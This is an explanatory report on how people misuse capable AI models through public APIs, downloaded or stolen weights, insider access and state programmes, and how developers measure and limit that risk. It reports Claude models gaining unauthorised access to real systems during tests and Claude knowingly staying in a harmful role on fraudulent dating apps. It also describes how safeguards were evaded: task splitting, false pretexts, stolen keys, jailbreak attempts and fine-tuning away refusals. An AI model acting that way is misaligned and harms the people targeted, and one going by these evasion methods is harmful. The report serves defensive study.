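# Misuse of capable AI through fine-tuned models, internal access and state programmes

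## How people reach a model and which safeguards stand in the way

Misusing an AI model means deliberately using it to cause harm. The models at issue are the general-purpose ones behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes people who used Claude to break into computer networks, run fake dating apps for fraud and build systems to track dissidents. Developers and governments also worry about rarer and much worse cases, above all help with biological weapons.

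The difficulty of misusing a model depends heavily on how a person reaches it. A chatbot customer faces filters and leaves a record that can get their account closed. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine leaves no such record. An engineer at the company that built the chatbot may work with a version with fewer filters than the public one.

Misuse is a different problem from a model doing harm that nobody asked for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists malicious use as one class of risk and puts loss of control over an AI system in another, with malfunctions. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. These incidents were not misuse, because the testers wanted to measure hacking skill and did not intend an attack on those systems. The tests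 were supposed to run without an internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the incidents partly to that kind of operational failure and partly to the models' readiness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

This report covers harm that people intend, including harm from models that someone has secretly trained to serve them. These models are included because a person chose their aim, though they may act without instructions at the time.

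### Where the safeguards sit

A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly against examples until the model produces useful output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Copying the files costs almost nothing compared with the cost of training a leading model, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars.

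A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Other people use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5 private but released a family of open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Open-weight models are usually less open than open-source ones, since most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and code. This matters little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and to change it.

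People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write up medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the answers they prefer more likely. Developers also write their own trick prompts and train the model to resist them.

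Refusal training changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model keeps its effect, but people can still get around it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft set of voluntary guidelines, warns that models trained to refuse will often comply once someone rewords the request or adds text to it. Bengio and colleagues note that newer models resist most of the well-known tricks, though attackers keep finding others. Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the training with more fine-tuning.

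Developers of closed models therefore add protection outside the weights. A safeguard classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Suppose a customer asks a closed model for help with malware. The request arrives at the developer's server, which can log it under the customer's account. A classifier may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through and the model does not refuse, a classifier can still block the answer. Software then checks the account's history for suspicious patterns, and staff can review what it flags and ban the user. Anthropic runs such classifiers in real time on the inputs and outputs of its generally released models.

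Developers can change safeguards that run on a server, so when a new way to get past a filter becomes known, they can install a fix for every user at once. However, classifiers take extra computing power and miss some attacks. Strict enforcement can also lock out legitimate safety researchers, so developers sometimes lift part of the protection for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

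Beyond the safeguards on its servers, the company sets rules for which employees may access the weights or use an unfiltered version of the model, and it has to keep intruders out. Specialists grade this security on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests logging employees' conversations with high-risk models, limiting these models to a subset of staff and requiring several employees to be present for access. Criminal law and regulation can punish a thief or a negligent company, but they do not block requests to a model.

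Safeguards on a server protect only what runs on that server. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied the downloadable models, states that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away after release, and that OpenAI could not then add protection or revoke access. Businesses that want the safeguards of OpenAI's own service may have to rebuild them themselves, which a criminal has no reason to do. Even on a developer's own service, a classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* illustrates.

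### Threat models, uplift and marginal risk

Whether a safeguard is adequate depends on whom it has to stop. Security specialists describe this in a threat model, which states who might cause harm, what resources and access they would have, what steps they would take, and what the result would be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute uses a similar "threat profile", which names the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm.

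A small gang of fraudsters with a few thousand dollars and an ordinary paid account could use a model to write messages that imitate a bank, then send them out, collect passwords and empty the victims' accounts. The developer can interrupt that plan by spotting the messages and closing the gang's account. If the gang uses a downloaded model instead, the developer can no longer intervene, and the remaining safeguards are the bank's own fraud controls and the police. The actor matters as much as the type of access. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a tool for finding software flaws calls for different threat profiles depending on whether a criminal organisation or a state uses it.

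Writing down the steps also shows which ones a model can help with. Serious harm usually takes several tasks, and a model may contribute to only some of them. A would-be poisoner still needs materials, equipment and a way to deliver the poison. Some of the most useful defences therefore work outside the model, such as the checks that DNA suppliers can run on orders for dangerous sequences.

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with a model than without it. If fraudsters could write 100 convincing messages a day unaided and 1,000 with a model, the uplift is the extra 900 messages a day and whatever additional losses they cause. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of the operations it uncovers. In experiments, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a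 weapon, so they use safer substitute tasks and have to guess how well the results apply to real weapons work.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already allow. Suppose the gang can already download a free model that writes 950 messages a day. A new model that writes 1,000 a day still gives large uplift over working unaided, but it adds only 50 messages a day to what the gang could already do, so by this measure it looks nearly harmless.

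Many arguments about releasing models depend on this choice of baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large increase in total risk. A developer that always compares its model with last month's competitors will miss that increase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, offers a way around this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and the policy suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline measures the accumulated change, but the marginal figure is the right one for deciding whether holding back a particular model would prevent anything. Anyone quoting either figure should say what they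 compared the model with.

### The routes to a model

When a model is offered as a public product, the developer controls it and can see how customers use it. But the person using an account may not be the customer it belongs to. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole an API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks while attacking other organisations.

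**A downloaded model** is under the user's control, and if it runs on the user's own hardware, nobody else has to see how it is used. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous version, which deters casual users but doesn't remove copies already on other machines.

How much this route matters depends on how good downloadable models are, and they are close behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For hacking ability the gap looks a little wider. An October 2026 study on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that the leading open-weight system, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's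 *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If those gaps hold, a server-side filter on a new ability gives defenders about half a year to patch software or tighten controls on materials before people can download a model with comparable ability and run it without the filter.

**A copied or stolen model.** Someone who steals a model's weights controls the model, and the developer can't see how it is used afterwards and may not even know of the theft. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer can see the requests used for distillation, though it may not recognise their purpose, and it can't see what people do with the finished copy.

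A stolen closed model may be more dangerous than an open-weight one of equal ability. A careful developer tests a model for the effects of hostile fine-tuning before publishing its weights, and can hold the release back. A developer that never meant to publish may have relied heavily on safeguards that run on its servers, which no longer apply once a thief runs the model elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues add that thieves face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that gives AI companies a reason to release their models safely.

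**Internal access.** The company controls the model, and whether anyone sees how an employee uses it depends on what the company logs and who reads the logs. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes unauthorised access, where an intruder gets in, from unauthorised use, where someone abuses legitimate access. Misuse by an employee who already has access is the second kind. The model may also be easier to misuse from inside, since companies keep research versions that have had no refusal training.

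Anthropic takes this route seriously enough to say that controls should bind people including its own chief executive. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone, and it applies once AI can automate or dramatically speed up research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most forms of internal use of its frontier models as agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such monitoring can expose an offender, but it comes too late to block the act and works poorly against someone senior enough to decide what the reviewers look at.

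In a state programme, a government agency, or a contractor under its direction, controls the model and decides who may know how it is used. The agency might train the model itself, adapt an open-weight one or buy a version from a company. Outside oversight depends on what courts, legislators and the supplier can find out, and secrecy laws may let them learn little.

A state's hackers can open an account like anyone else, so the type of actor does not determine the route to a model. Anthropic's review describes one group, which the company links to Russian espionage, that built its operations around Claude and went after more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group used the model to set up phishing sites and to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it. Because all of this ran through a commercial service, Anthropic was able to find the group and disrupt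 its work.

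## Misuse through public products and APIs

A hosted product is the baseline for judging other routes to a model because it gives the developer several chances to stop a harmful request. Each can fail for a different reason.

### From refusal to ban

Refusal training works best against plainly malicious requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages, but that its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. In another case, Claude declined to write a weekly report on unrest for a user linked to the Chinese police. The user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning.

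A model may also lack the context to recognise harm. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human matches. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no single exchange revealed the scheme for making users pay. But in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, and Claude stayed in character anyway.

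A classifier screens requests separately from the model, so it can block a user who gets past the model's own refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with a new set of classifiers. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of early sessions. Outside testers invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

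Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques. It aims to make them take so much time and effort that it can catch an attacker before anyone uses them at scale. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends a similar standard for the whole industry. Under that standard, developers whose models could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons should present a strong case that their safeguards are hard to bypass reliably and for long.

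Strict filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a filter that blocked only obvious attacks would miss disguised ones. Researchers at Amazon still got past Fable 5's filter and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code, which would make the marginal risk small. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. The earlier filters already interfered with routine security work, according to tests described in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker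 risk model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The industry has no agreed way to decide how serious such a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the technique. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion.

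Human investigators can trace a blocked request to a larger operation. In May 2026 a classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for weeks. The work, on how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system, could serve vaccine research as well as weapons. The application listed a military research institute as the site of the work, so Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries that the company does not serve.

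Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days. The platform's developer had also arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. The classifier and the investigation both worked as intended in this case, but Anthropic later found that Claude had helped edit write-ups of the same chikungunya research.

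Banned users move between companies, so companies need to warn each other. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to an operation that produced fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Companies also use their investigations to improve their filters. In 2025 a criminal used Claude to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, and sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company banned the accounts, started work on a classifier for that type of attack and gave technical details to partners.

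### Where the developer's view breaks down

All of this depends on seeing what users do. A social network usually first sees a propaganda campaign when the posts are already circulating, whereas the model's developer may see the plans, invented personas and drafts. Users also reveal who they are. Staff of Iranian propaganda bodies hid their location from Anthropic but then named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Outside investigators have usually had to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic, however, could infer that a rocket test in northern Yemen had failed, because the builders returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

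AI companies have a harder time recognising misuse when a user divides the work. The Yemeni group spread its missile software over many sessions so that no single one showed the purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but let others through. A buyer who claimed to work at a Moscow design bureau asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. These were mundane on their own, but alongside the buyer's briefings to a director, they showed a scheme to get around European export controls. A reviewer can connect such pieces if they are all in one account's history. The dating-app studio, however, used models from several companies for different jobs, so no single company had the whole record.

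An account's history is misleading when the account has been stolen. In spring 2026 a politically motivated French-speaking hacker attacked European parties, media and think tanks for a month, using only other people's API keys. The hacker breached at least 14 of 42 targets, and the activity was logged under the keys' rightful owners. Resellers, by contrast, put many people behind one account. Anthropic found one such account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Software that looks for suspicious changes in one person's behaviour is of little use on a shared account like this.

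Some business customers have agreements that nobody will keep a record of their conversations. A classifier can still act in real time, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards. The chikungunya platform relied on such a service. Anthropic now requires all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater ability to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promises to log every time staff read the data and not to train new models on it. Mishcon de Reya thinks the rule may put off some privacy-conscious users. A month of records would cover the hacker's whole campaign against European parties, but only a fraction of a year-long research programme.

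Banning a user also doesn't disable what they have already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude as the main engineer on a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, and the consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic could end the consultant's access to Claude but could not stop the platform from operating, because it runs on local computers with local models.

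### What the threat reports have found

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation, detected that September, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques and campaigns, describes the link to China only as likely.

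The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that broke an attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. The persistence of the activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts and notified victims, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

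Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. This share does not measure uplift, because skilled state hackers might have broken into the same organisations with a larger staff. The operators also had to spend time checking Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

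Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They picked accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, so the sample covers only some of the accounts the company banned. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack. In total, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered.

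The study scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also saw more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, which suggests that behaviour also changed. However, the score includes the company's own judgement of how much Claude helped, so its rise isn't independent evidence of growing uplift.

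In this scoring, a user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques the user tried (0.27). The spies of September 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but received the maximum score of 100. Unlike those accounts, they had software that linked the techniques into a largely automatic attack. A filter that looks for individual dangerous techniques could easily rank such a group alongside ordinary criminals.

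Anthropic's September 2026 review is broader, covering activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation by rival labs. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda bodies, commercial spyware vendors, criminals and individuals with political motives. "Disrupted" generally means Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to an operation.

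Links to a state varied in closeness and certainty. One operation used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria and recruit informants among people close to Uyghur armed units there. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that a contractor ran it for Chinese state security. Another Chinese-speaking group, two of whose members were undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations worldwide. One of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Such work once needed a team of specialists, so an attacker's skill is now weaker evidence of government involvement.

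Most of the content from the nine influence operations drew little or no real audience, and the content that reached the most people was carried by state media that already had listeners. In one of the six weapons cases, the Yemeni group test-fired a rocket, but Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. The company does not allege that the scientists in its five biology cases meant harm. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

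Nearly all the misuse involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, a distillation case, used a model as strong as Fable 5. Stricter filters may be part of the reason. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals used only two of Claude's weakest models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was therefore limited and mostly clerical. Fable 5 was also publicly available for only about two months of the period, which left less time to misuse it and to discover the misuse.

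A company can report only the misuse it detects. Mishcon de Reya notes that the most sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the 832 accounts probably understate their activity. The published cases may overstate ordinary misuse, since Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones. Neither the account study nor the case studies show how often customers misuse Claude or what share of misuse the company catches.

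Anthropic also makes its own assessments of uplift. It has no comparison group doing the same work unaided, and it has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful and its safeguards as effective. Outsiders have confirmed parts of the record. Microsoft published its own account of how the Russian-linked group infected hotel guests' devices, and in 2023 journalists exposed a surveillance vendor whose product closely resembles one that a user was building with Claude. These reports are good evidence that the operations were real, but outsiders would need the transcripts or a controlled experiment to check how much Claude added.

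### Vetted access

Some legitimate customers need the abilities that the filters block. A security team has to find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does, and a vaccine researcher may need to know how a virus evades the immune system. Under vetted access, a developer checks who such customers are and lifts some of the safeguards for them.

In April 2026, Anthropic first released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Wider access would depend on whether the company could build sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Axios also reports that, in a test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. This helps explain the caution, because organisations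 often take far longer to install a fix.

In June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale with its filters in place, and Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. The company also planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry filters lifted but the cybersecurity filters still on. Since the weights are the same, Anthropic can widen, narrow or withdraw a customer's access by changing settings on its servers. Guru and colleagues explain that the company's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders continue work that could serve either attack or defence.

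The case for vetting users is strongest where a filter can't detect a request's purpose. Two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to design or modify toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. The biology classifier let most of this through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

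Identity checks would not have settled these cases, however, because both researchers worked in official national programmes and the company would still have had to decide which institutions and governments to trust. One of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins and viral proteins were involved. An identity check at the start could not have revealed that, so vetted customers still need monitoring.

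Governments may also want to decide who gets access. On 12 June 2026, after learning of Amazon's bypass, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations two weeks later and lifted the controls on 30 June.

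Thieves also target organisations with special access. A Russian-speaking criminal group broke into an AI vendor's testing system, stole the vendor's API keys and later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that every attempt failed. If a thief did obtain a vetted customer's key, the relevant filters would already be off, and only refusal training and later review would remain to stop the misuse.

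## What malicious fine-tuning changes and how its risk is measured

Refusal training is the main safeguard left on a downloaded model. Malicious fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model for a harmful purpose, can remove the model's refusals and raise its skill in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. Developers sometimes do both to their own models before release to estimate the worst that anyone else could do with them.

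### Why refusals are cheaper to remove than skills are to add

A language model writes its answer in pieces about a word long, assigning a probability to each possible next piece given everything written so far. Training on examples adjusts the model's weights to make the words in those examples more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next word. A word with a probability of 0.9 adds an error of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the weights most strongly where the model's predictions differ most from the examples.

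The other main method is reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can teach refusals this way, and someone can later undo that training by rewarding compliance instead.

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, when they learn to predict vast amounts of text. That knowledge is hard to remove with later training. Refusal training mostly teaches the model when to withhold it, so a model that declines to explain a piece of malware may still be able to explain it well. The first words of an answer also strongly affect the rest, since a model that opens with the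 first step of an explanation instead of an apology usually goes on to explain rather than refuse. A modest change in the probabilities of a few opening words can therefore change the whole answer.

Making a model more willing to comply doesn't help with something it never learned. To add a laboratory skill, someone has to find training examples that contain the missing knowledge, or give the model practice tasks whose results can be scored as success or failure.

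Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could weaken the refusals of chatbots of the time. Casper and colleagues cite this study among others in which changes to a model, including fine-tuning on harmless data, brought out harmful behaviour. A company that adapts a model for customer service may therefore weaken the model's refusals by accident.

Deliberately removing safeguards has since become routine. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to do this. Others use "abliteration", which edits the weights directly to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals. In July 2026, an article from CTC West Point, the terrorism research centre at the US military academy, described a pilot test in which abliterated models had almost no guardrails left. The clearest harm so far comes from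 modified open-weight image models, which Casper and colleagues report have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### What each aim costs

Removing refusals costs little. A team testing Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, spent less than $500 on computing to fine-tune it, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* In Anthropic's tests, the figure was about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a much stronger model that Z.ai released in August 2026, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Neither figure includes wages. Many users need neither the money nor the skill, because they can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

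Running the largest models is a bigger practical obstacle. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. It is far too large for an ordinary laptop, so a small group would probably have to rent servers, which would at least create a payment record with the company that owns them.

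Raising a model's skill in a harmful field takes expert data, engineers who can run reinforcement learning on a large model, and enough computing power for many practice attempts. Practice is also harder in some subjects than in others. A program can check within seconds whether an attempt to break into a computer system worked, while a biological experiment may take weeks and require a laboratory. The groups best able to do this training may need the model's help least, but one of them could publish its trained model for people who couldn't have made it themselves.

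### Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without handing over its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the training and hosts the result. The developer can inspect the examples, test the altered model before anyone uses it and withdraw it later. Research has shown that this inspection can miss harmful training, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies that broke models' safeguards used such services. However, the developer's classifiers and logs still apply to the fine-tuned model, so a customer who gets harmful training past the inspection has removed only one layer of protection.

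### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, developers releasing open-weight models commonly estimated the potential for harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker would not use the version tested this way. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, and tested the result before the company decided whether to release the weights. They used a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

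The researchers who tested gpt-oss assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They also assumed that the attacker could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because anyone who could would gain much less from downloading it. To imitate such an attacker at full strength, they used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

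Researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

#### The biology arm

For biology, the team trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it practice questions from public and in-house collections. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they created extra exercises for that skill.

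The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below the "High" level in its policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The team used an internal, helpful-only version of o3 without refusal training. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

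| Biology test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge rarely written down | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
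| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing failed experiments, using unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The Gryphon test shows why the choice of version matters. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model exceeded the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. On debugging protocols, the altered model fell short of the experts even after the extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a DeepSeek model with web browsing.

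#### The cybersecurity arm

For hacking, the team used "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained the model on 264 of them, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out several steps in a row.

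This training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it. No model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between the biology and hacking results to how much capability there was to unlock in each. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Training on a few hundred puzzles did not fix these problems in a model that had already been trained extensively to work as an agent.

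They also estimated how repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1%, it takes 138 attempts to reach a 75% chance. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the team replaced *k* with *k*^α, where α reflects how similar the attempts are. Fitted to their results, the formula gave 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live network hundreds of failures would risk setting off alarms.

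#### The case for release

OpenAI released gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision. The altered model scored below o3 overall, and o3 was below High, which suggests that gpt-oss was not dangerous enough in absolute terms to withhold. The team also argues that the marginal risk was small, because other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests and publishing it would add little to what attackers could download. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

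Nobody could download o3, so anyone who misused it had to do so on OpenAI's servers. A downloadable model slightly weaker than o3 could still have been a real gain for someone whose accounts OpenAI kept closing, so the fact that gpt-oss was below o3 is not evidence of low marginal risk. The relevant comparison is with other open-weight models, and it probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The team did not maliciously fine-tune those models or give them the same tools, so their scores likely understate the harm they could do in the worst case.

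### What a developer's best effort can bound

A failed attempt by OpenAI to make its model dangerous is better evidence of low risk than a high refusal rate. Few criminal groups could match OpenAI's staff or training software, and its team was well placed to know the model's weak points. If its best effort in mid-2025 produced a modest result, a less capable attacker using similar methods at the time would probably have done no better.

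Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their study doesn't give a firm upper limit. Their training data was small and patchy. It had plenty of cryptography puzzles, for example, but no real software flaws unknown to the software's maker. They used simple agent software, though other researchers had improved results by having one model direct several others. They did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. A state with its own weapons scientists might have better biological data than OpenAI could collect.

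Scores averaged over many tests also don't show which tasks a model can do. Making a weapon takes a series of tasks, and a group that already has a good virologist may need help with only one of them. That group would care about the model's score on that task, whatever the average.

The result also becomes less reliable over time, because OpenAI tested gpt-oss once, while people can keep and alter their copies indefinitely. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger model at more than three million a month. Later attackers can apply better agent software and new training data to the same weights, and they may also need less expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI models can help people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models, which work with material such as genetic sequences.

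This matters less than it might seem for gpt-oss itself, because an attacker in late 2026 would download a stronger model. The more useful question is how much capability a determined trainer could add to that stronger model.

Z.ai's GLM models offer some evidence of what further training can change. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out in June, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double GLM-5.2's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). On one of Anthropic's tests, which requires taking full control of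 a program's execution, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%.

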